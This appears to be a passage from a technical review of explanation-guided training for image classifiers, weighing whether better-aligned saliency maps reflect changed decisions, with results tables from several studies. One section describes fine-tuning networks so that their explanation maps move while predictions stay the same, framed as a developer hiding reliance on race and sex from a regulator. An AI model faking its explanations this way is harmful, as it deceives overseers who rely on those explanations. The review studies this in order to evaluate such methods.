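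| Caltech101 | LabelMe | 38.89 | 41.64 | 42.24 |
| Caltech101 | SUN09 | 42.03 | 43.87 | 48.04 |
| SUN09 | VOC2007 | 64.65 | 66.76 | 61.01 |
| SUN09 | LabelMe | 59.66 | 57.78 | 62.07 |
| SUN09 | Caltech101 | 73.37 | 83.24 | 65.77 |

ALIGN beats ordinary training in 8 of the 12 pairs, and the average gain across all pairs is 1.3 points. If each pair were a coin toss, 8 or more wins would occur about 19% of the time. The pairs also aren't independent, because each group of three shares a training collection. Classifiers trained on LabelMe gained 5 to 7 points in all three tests, while those trained on SUN09 lost accuracy in two of three.

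Accuracy and AUC, the ranking measure from the lung cancer study, also move in opposite directions for several dataset pairs. From LabelMe to VOC2007, for example, ALIGN raised accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered AUC from 71.65% to 69.09%.

The comparison with DRE comes closer to isolating the effect of the mask loss. ALIGN is more accurate than DRE in 9 of the 12 pairs, but it is 17 points worse when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101. Its learned masks may have picked up a shortcut in the SUN09 photographs.

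On the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, ALIGN beat ordinary training in only 6 of 12 pairs of locations. The average gain of 0.7 points depended on one pair, location 38 to location 100, where accuracy rose from 18.75% to 43.01%. Over the other 11 pairs, ALIGN was on average 1.5 points worse.

### Human judgements of fake faces

An outline of the object gives little guidance for telling photographs of faces from computer-generated ones, because the face fills most of the picture. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) instead had 363 participants look at pairs of one real and one generated face, pick out the real or the fake one, and highlight the regions that supported their choice.

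The team averaged only the annotations from correct answers into a map for each image, which gave 1,821 training images. The explanation loss was the squared difference between this human map and the network's class activation map, and it had the same weight as the classification loss (λ = 1). The test set had 100,000 real faces and 600,000 faces from six image generators.

Guidance raised the AUC for all four network architectures, with ten runs each. When Boyd and colleagues added the same loss to an existing detector of generated faces, its AUC rose from 0.554 to 0.591, where 0.5 is chance. They describe the six generators as unseen in training, but at most five were new, because half of the generated faces shown to participants came from StyleGAN2, one of the six.

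Networks trained the ordinary way on seven times as many images were still less accurate than the guided networks. For two of the four architectures, they were also less accurate than networks trained the ordinary way on the original set. The additional images came from the same sources, so the networks probably learned more about those sources than about generated faces in general. Masks from a program that outlines facial regions helped less than the human maps, which suggests that people's choice of regions within the face was useful.

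Piland and colleagues later tried to improve on the CYBORG loss, which constrains only the map for the correct class. The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose the map for "fake" has a value of 2 on the face and 0 at the edge of the picture, and the map for "real" has 2 on the face and −3 at the edge. The "fake" map lies entirely on the face, but the difference between the maps is 0 on the face and 3 at the edge, so the classifier's choice depends only on the edge.

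The first method therefore compares the human map with the difference between the two class maps. The per-class method trains the correct class's map to match the human map and the other class's map to match the inverse of the human map. The contrast method also trains the correct class's map to match the human map, but it trains the other class's map to match the inverse of the network's own map for the correct class. The baseline is CYBORG-style guided training, so the AUC gains below are relative to existing guidance rather than ordinary training.

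| Task | Baseline | Difference | Per-class | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces, mostly new generators | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |
| Fake or altered irises, new type of attack | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays, no planned shift | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |

For faces, the difference method raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.09 on each of the four generators in the StyleGAN family, one of which supplied training images. But the AUC fell on the other two generators, from 0.576 to 0.555 on ProGAN and from 0.376 to 0.348 on StarGAN. The method seems to have improved generalisation to generators closely related to one used in training, but not to unrelated ones.

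On irises, the contrast method's gain was 0.004, while the standard deviation across runs and attack types was about 0.09. On X-rays, all three methods did about 0.01 worse than the baseline, a larger difference than chance alone would usually produce over ten runs with standard deviations of 0.005 or less.

### Small training sets

A small training set can contain shortcuts that exist only by coincidence. Suppose there are three training images for each of two classes and 100 irrelevant background features, each present or absent at random. Any one feature separates the classes perfectly with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, so about three of the 100 will. With 20 images per class, practically none will. A mask that excludes the background rules out all such coincidences, which may be one reason a small λ helped in the few-shot experiments.

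Chest X-rays with detailed annotations are also scarce. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a vision transformer to detect four findings, using 3,025 X-rays for training and validation and 553 for testing. Their loss has two explanation terms:

total loss = classification loss + α × human loss + β × distinctness loss

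Here α and β are both 1. The human loss compares the network's attention map for each finding with the region that radiologists marked. The distinctness loss needs no annotations. It is the average cosine similarity between the attention maps of different findings, so it is lowest when the four maps don't overlap. These are the test results in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Training | AUC | F1 | MCC |
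|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 88.1 | not legible | 57.5 |
| With human loss | 88.4 | 66.9 | 56.3 |
| With distinctness loss | 89.3 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| With both | 89.3 | 69.4 | 58.3 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the yes-or-no answers agree with the labels.

The distinctness loss alone accounts for the whole gain in AUC. The human loss alone raised the AUC by 0.3 points and lowered the MCC by 1.2. Adding the human loss to the distinctness loss raised both F1 and MCC by 1.8 points, but with standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points, these gains could be due to chance. When Shu and colleagues added random noise to the test images, networks trained with both losses performed almost identically to those trained with only the distinctness loss.

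In a presentation of this work, Shu and colleagues report that the combined method detected 69.7% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, compared with 63.8% for the unguided network. They estimate that the higher sensitivity could catch atelectasis in more than 15,900 additional patients a year after chest surgery in the United States. The presentation doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and a network would also detect more cases if it reported atelectasis more readily.

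### Earlier reports of gains in both measures

The hope that one loss term could improve both explanations and predictions predates these experiments. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced CDEP, one of the five explanation losses that Friedrich and colleagues later compared. The 2019 paper's argument assumes that the explanation method produces truthful explanations. Viviano and colleagues describe the gains from this and similar methods as generally small on real data and much more impressive on synthetic data.

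*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks trained on ImageNet with data on which image features people rely on. The more accurate networks tended to be less aligned with people, a pattern that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports for three datasets. But when Fel and colleagues trained networks to match human strategies, using a method called the neural harmonizer, both alignment and accuracy improved.

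These two results are compatible. The 84 networks differ in size, design and training data, any of which could raise accuracy and lower alignment. The trade-off across these networks therefore doesn't show what happens when training pushes a single network towards human explanations. The harmonizer tests that directly, and its gain on ImageNet is notable because the dataset is large and has no planted shortcut.

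### Better accuracy without better maps

Viviano and colleagues tested whether gains in accuracy come from better maps. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one collection and 90% of the sick patients from the other. The test images reversed this pattern. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

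They compared five ways of using masks. The first trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff gives the network both the full image and a shuffled copy, and penalises differences between its internal features for the two. The adversarial method has a similar aim, but uses a second network trained to distinguish the two sets of features. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the class scores and penalises it outside the mask. The fifth method is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The table shows AUC without and with the shift and, for the shifted case only, the overlap (intersection-over-union) between the input-gradient map and the mask.

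| Training | Heart: AUC without shift | Heart: AUC with shift | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC without shift | Pneumonia: AUC with shift | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
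| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Without the shift, the only gain was 0.01, from GradMask on the heart task. With the shift, several methods helped substantially, but these were not always the ones with the best maps. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. It apparently stopped the network from following the shortcut without teaching it to recognise pneumonia.

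The poor result for the gradient penalty may be weak evidence against the method. Viviano and colleagues searched for λ only between 0.0001 and 10, far below the 1000 that Ross and colleagues usually used, so they may have missed a strong enough penalty.

The study also doesn't rule out a link between maps and generalisation in other settings. In a synthetic test, networks had to count crosses while a small box in one corner revealed the answer during training. Better overlap between the maps and the masks went with better accuracy after the box switched corners. The box lay entirely outside the masks, whereas differences between hospitals or viewing directions can affect the whole X-ray, including the part inside the mask.

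### What separates gains from failures

Guidance has little to correct unless the network relies on a shortcut that changes at test time. To check for this reliance, Zhang and colleagues added text tags to chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy patients and "XYZ" for those with pneumonia, then swapped the tags on the test images. A network that ignores the tags should give the same answers after the swap. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can run this kind of test on an ordinary classifier before paying for any masks.

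The mask must also exclude the shortcut while keeping the evidence for the label. A box around a bird does this fairly well on Waterbirds. In the heart task, Viviano and colleagues used a circular mask that removed only the edges of the X-ray, so the classifier could still use any difference between the hospitals that appeared in the middle of the image.

Even with a good mask, the penalty has to act on the part of the network that encodes the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient penalties, which had worked in shallower networks, could let the tags re-emerge in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. A similar effect might explain why the standard ResNet-50 improved on Waterbirds with guidance at the final layer but not at the input.

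Zhang et al. and Viviano et al. tuned λ on validation images in which the shortcut had changed, so their results show what guidance can achieve when such images are available. Rao et al. used a fixed λ on Waterbirds and chose checkpoints without using images with unusual backgrounds. Their gains are a better guide for someone who only has images containing the shortcut.

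## Whether a better-aligned map means a changed decision

Viviano and colleagues found networks that generalised better without better maps. A map can also improve without a change in how the network classifies. In the October chest X-ray sweep, EfficientNet-B1's energy score more than quadrupled, while its micro-F1 hardly changed. Perhaps the network stopped using the X-ray outside the marked regions and didn't need that information. Or perhaps training changed only its Grad-CAM map, and it classifies as before. Faruqui and Dubey caution that better alignment doesn't establish that the marked regions cause the predictions.

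*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) reports an even smaller difference. For one network, ConvNeXt-T, average classification scores over five runs were the same to three decimal places with and without the alignment loss. If the classifier had switched to different evidence, it would probably have changed its answer on at least a few images.

### How a map can move while the output stays the same

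In the earlier waterbird example, a filter for glossy surfaces had a value of 4 in the cell that showed water. Suppose the network averages each feature map over the grid before a final linear layer, so every cell of this filter's map has the same weight of 0.5. The filter also covers neighbouring parts of the picture, so training could shift its response to the water one cell up, onto the bird.

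| | Top left (bird) | Top right (bird) | Bottom left (water) | Bottom right (leaves) | Sum | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum before | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum after | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 1.00 |

In such a network, the class score is the sum of the four cells before ReLU, plus a constant. That sum is 4 in both rows. The energy score becomes perfect, but the network depends on the water just as much as before.

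### Moving maps on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that real networks allow this kind of change. They imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer hides this from a regulator by changing the model's explanations instead of its predictions.

Like guided training, their method uses a classification loss plus λ times a loss on the map. In one version, the map loss is the squared difference between the saliency map and a fixed mask of the picture's outer frame, which usually contains little to see. They fine-tuned three networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows results for training on Grad-CAM maps. The last three columns give the share of 10,000 new images on which each method's map closely matched the frame mask. Layer-wise relevance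 propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned networks so that their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the frame of the image, and accuracy fell by less than two points. To test whether the networks had also changed what they relied on, they disturbed image regions one after another and measured the effect on the prediction. They ran this test on a DenseNet-121 fine-tuned to lower the saliency of its originally most salient regions. Disturbing regions in the order given by the original map affected the fine-tuned network almost exactly as it affected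 the original one. Using the order given by the new map had less effect than using a random order. The fine-tuned network therefore still relied mostly on regions that its map no longer highlighted.

These experiments show that a map can change without the decision changing, but not that this happens in ordinary guided training, where the mask covers the object. An accurate classifier can hardly base its decisions on the frame, but it can base them on the bird, so training with a sensible mask could change what the classifier relies on and not only the map.

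### Training towards and away from the mask

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, used masks that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned one copy of a network towards the masks and another copy away from them. With S for the saliency map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and M for the mask, the losses for one image are

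alignment loss = Σ (S − M)²

misalignment loss = Σ (S − (1 − M))²

They added one of these to the cross-entropy and found that λ = 1 was enough. The next table shows results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. The hit rate is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the mask.

| Finding | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Towards the mask | Away from the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
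| Atelectasis | Hit rate | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | AUC | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Hit rate | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, the network trained away from the mask improved its predictions as much as the network trained toward it. The likely cause is the extra training on 668 expert-labelled X-rays, 45% of which showed the finding, compared with about 3% of the original training images. A study with only the first two result columns would have reported better maps together with better predictions.

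A larger comparison covered three architectures, four other saliency methods and two ways of initialising the networks. Averaged over findings, the aligned network had the higher AUC in 18 of the 24 pairs, by 0.03 on average. Correct masks might explain this gap, but so could something other than the position of the saliency, such as variation between single runs. The average gap was 0.04 in the six pairs that used LRP, even though fine-tuning largely failed to move those maps. The other maps were also harder to move than Grad-CAM maps. Energy scores differed between aligned and misaligned networks by at most 0.174, for a Swin transformer whose AUC was 0.724 in one direction and 0.723 in the other.

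### A penalty that acts only near the training images

An input-gradient map has a different weakness. It shows only how the network's output responds to slight changes in the pixels, but replacing water with land is a large change. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that penalizing these gradients therefore constrains the network only near its training images, unless something else keeps the network very smooth.

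Suppose a single number b describes the background, with b = −1 for land and b = 1 for water, and the network's output is

f(b) = 1.5b − 0.5b³

The output is −1 on land and 1 on water, so the background alone determines it. Yet its derivative with respect to the background b is 1.5 − 1.5b², which is zero on land (b = −1) and on water (b = 1). If every training image has one of these two backgrounds, the gradient penalty is zero, and no value of λ will change the network.

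Smoothness closes this loophole. If the slope of f can change by at most κ per unit of b, and the slope is zero at both ends, then f can rise by at most κ between land and water. With κ = 0.2, switching the background would change the output by no more than 0.2. But smoothing usually applies to the whole network, so it also limits how sharply the output can respond to the bird.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian process regression, a method of fitting curves with adjustable smoothness. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, the output still changes by at least a minimum amount when the irrelevant feature moves, and this minimum shrinks only as the curves become smoother. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, penalising its gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was vertical at each training point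 but curved in between, and it straightened only when they added a strong penalty on parameter size.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to Grad-CAM, because in a network that averages its last feature maps, the gradient with respect to those maps is the same for every image. Grad-CAM's weakness in such a network is the one shown in the waterbird table, where a filter's response moves to another cell.

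Varied training images also weaken the objection. If their backgrounds took many values of b between −1 and 1, the penalty would flatten f at all of them, so f could rise only a little in between.

### Evidence that decisions can change

Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer works is a direct reply to the objection, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues provide some of it themselves. They compared the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with training on images whose irrelevant pixels a program had altered to cause mistakes. In one dataset, half of each picture is a digit and the other half a decoy that reveals the label. In the test images, the decoy matches a wrong label. Another dataset has healthy and diseased leaves, and the test images have their background replaced by a constant value. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

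| Training | Digits | Leaves, average | Leaves, worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 71.3 | 54.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| Altered pixels | 67.6 | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| Both | 96.9 | 79.4 | 76.7 |

A network that followed the decoy would get nearly every test digit wrong, so the rise in accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5% must come from different decisions. The same is true of at least some of the gains on Waterbirds. But the penalty did not fully remove the network's sensitivity to the decoy. On the training digits, the guided network's typical gradient on the decoy was still about a quarter as large as its gradient on the digit. The ratio was 0.05 for a network trained to withstand any change to the decoy within set limits.

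A gain in accuracy on one group of images is weaker evidence. The same study includes photographs of skin lesions, and half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, as expected if the network had stopped relying on patches. But accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Both changes would also occur if the network had only become more likely to classify any lesion as harmless.

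### Maps from a method that training did not target

One way to tell whether training changed the decision or only the map is to compute the maps with a different saliency method. If the network relies more on the object, methods that hide parts of the picture and measure the effect should also assign more importance to the object. If only the map targeted in training improves, the decision probably hasn't changed much.

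Dembinsky and colleagues ran this test in 2026. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained networks with two losses on input gradients, one penalising saliency outside the object and the other penalising mismatch between the map and the mask. They then computed maps with six methods.

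The plain gradient maps improved, as did those from two related methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The gains were weaker and less consistent with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image. The two losses raised the energy score by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose each λ by its accuracy on those same test images.

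A second explanation method is a useful check only if it is different enough from the first. When Heo, Joo and Moon moved ResNet-50's LRP maps to the image frame, the gradient maps also moved there on 81.1% of images and the Grad-CAM maps on 42.1%. Related methods can therefore agree even when the decision hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that the improvement from their training method also appeared under an independent saliency method, but they say this doesn't prove what the network relies on.

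Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether each map was faithful, meaning that it identified the pixels the network actually used. They removed pixels in steps, once from the most salient down and once from the least salient up, and recorded whether the prediction survived. With Lᵢ and Mᵢ equal to 1 if it survived step i of the least-salient-first and most-salient-first orders, and 0 otherwise, the score over n steps is

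faithfulness = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Suppose pixels are removed in four steps. If the prediction fails immediately when the most salient pixels are removed first, but survives three steps when the least salient are removed first, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. A map scores 0 if the order of removal makes no difference.

For a ResNet-18 trained with the corner square at 95%, a combination of four losses improved accuracy without the shortcut, increased reliance on the object and improved the maps, but faithfulness fell. The researchers conclude that training moved the explanation further towards the object than it moved the network's behaviour. High faithfulness means that the map can be trusted, but the network may still use the wrong evidence, since an unguided network that relies on the square can have a perfectly faithful map of the square.

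### Changing the background

Researchers can test the decision without saliency maps by altering the image. They keep the object, replace or blur the background, and measure how much the output changes. If guidance changed the decision, the guided network's output should change less than the unguided network's. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure of this change than accuracy.

A blank background can also change the output because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Using backgrounds from other photographs reduces this problem. It also helps to test the background alone, since a network whose output doesn't depend on the image at all would also appear stable.

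Dembinsky and colleagues therefore tested every network on both parts:

object preference = accuracy on the object alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

The two losses on gradients increased this preference in some settings, but the changes were small and irregular. The clearest change came from a method with no saliency loss, which trains the network to label both the original pictures and copies that show only the object. It raised accuracy on images with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 points on average and shifted reliance towards the object, especially for the corner square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the object. Another method taught the network to be uncertain when the object was missing. This sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often lowered accuracy on the object alone as well, so the preference has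 to be read alongside both accuracies.

These results suggest that masks can be more useful for editing the training images than for constraining a map. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-S, their saliency method averaged 77.5%, compared with 75.9% and 74.9% for two methods that used the same masks to remove or swap backgrounds. But the test images were unaltered, and using the background can help on such images.

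### Masks with no meaning

If guidance works because the masks mark the right regions, meaningless masks should not work. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using systems that answer questions about pictures. Such systems often guess from the question alone, and the test set penalises this because its common answers differ from those in training. The team studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a system to be more sensitive to regions people consider important.

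| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary system) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Marked by people as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

All the versions gained eight or nine points. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to a general disruption of training that weakened the systems' bias towards common answers, since accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. A loss that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, reached a similar accuracy, 48.9%. The real regions improved the systems' explanations more than the meaningless ones did, but the better explanations brought no additional accuracy.

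In image classification, the results with ALIGN's brightness masks are a similar reason for caution. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Slight noise in the guiding maps hardly affected performance, but heavy noise clearly reduced it. Better guiding maps raised accuracy on unfamiliar photo collections, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. The content of the maps evidently mattered in these tests, although heavy noise may also be harmful in itself.

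Shuffling the masks between images is a cleaner control, because it preserves their shapes and sizes. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) did this with records of where people looked in each picture. A vision transformer trained on the correct pairs matched human gaze better on all five measures than one trained on shuffled pairs, so the better match wasn't just a generic effect of extra training. To show that the decision changed too, the two networks would have to differ in accuracy when the backgrounds are changed. If most objects are near the centre, shuffled masks may still be partly right, so the control may understate the value of correct ones.

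### Reading a flat accuracy line

A curve of accuracy against alignment leaves out the quantity that distinguishes the two readings. Here are three invented networks:

| Network | Energy score | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy with backgrounds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.40 | 90% | 70% |
| Guided, decision changed | 0.80 | 90% | 88% |
| Guided, only the map changed | 0.80 | 90% | 70% |

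The two guided networks would occupy the same point on the curve, but only the first has become more reliable, with no loss of accuracy. The second network's better map may even be harmful, because it now hides a shortcut that the unguided network's map might have revealed.

A gain in alignment with no loss of accuracy is more plausible when the background adds little to accuracy. If a classifier trained without backgrounds does as well as an ordinary one, such a gain could easily be genuine. If it does much worse, a large gain in alignment with no loss of accuracy is a reason to suspect that the map has changed but the decision has not. A modest loss of accuracy can then be more encouraging. Several of the networks that Dembinsky and colleagues made more robust were less accurate on images that still contained the shortcut, as one would expect of networks that had stopped using it.
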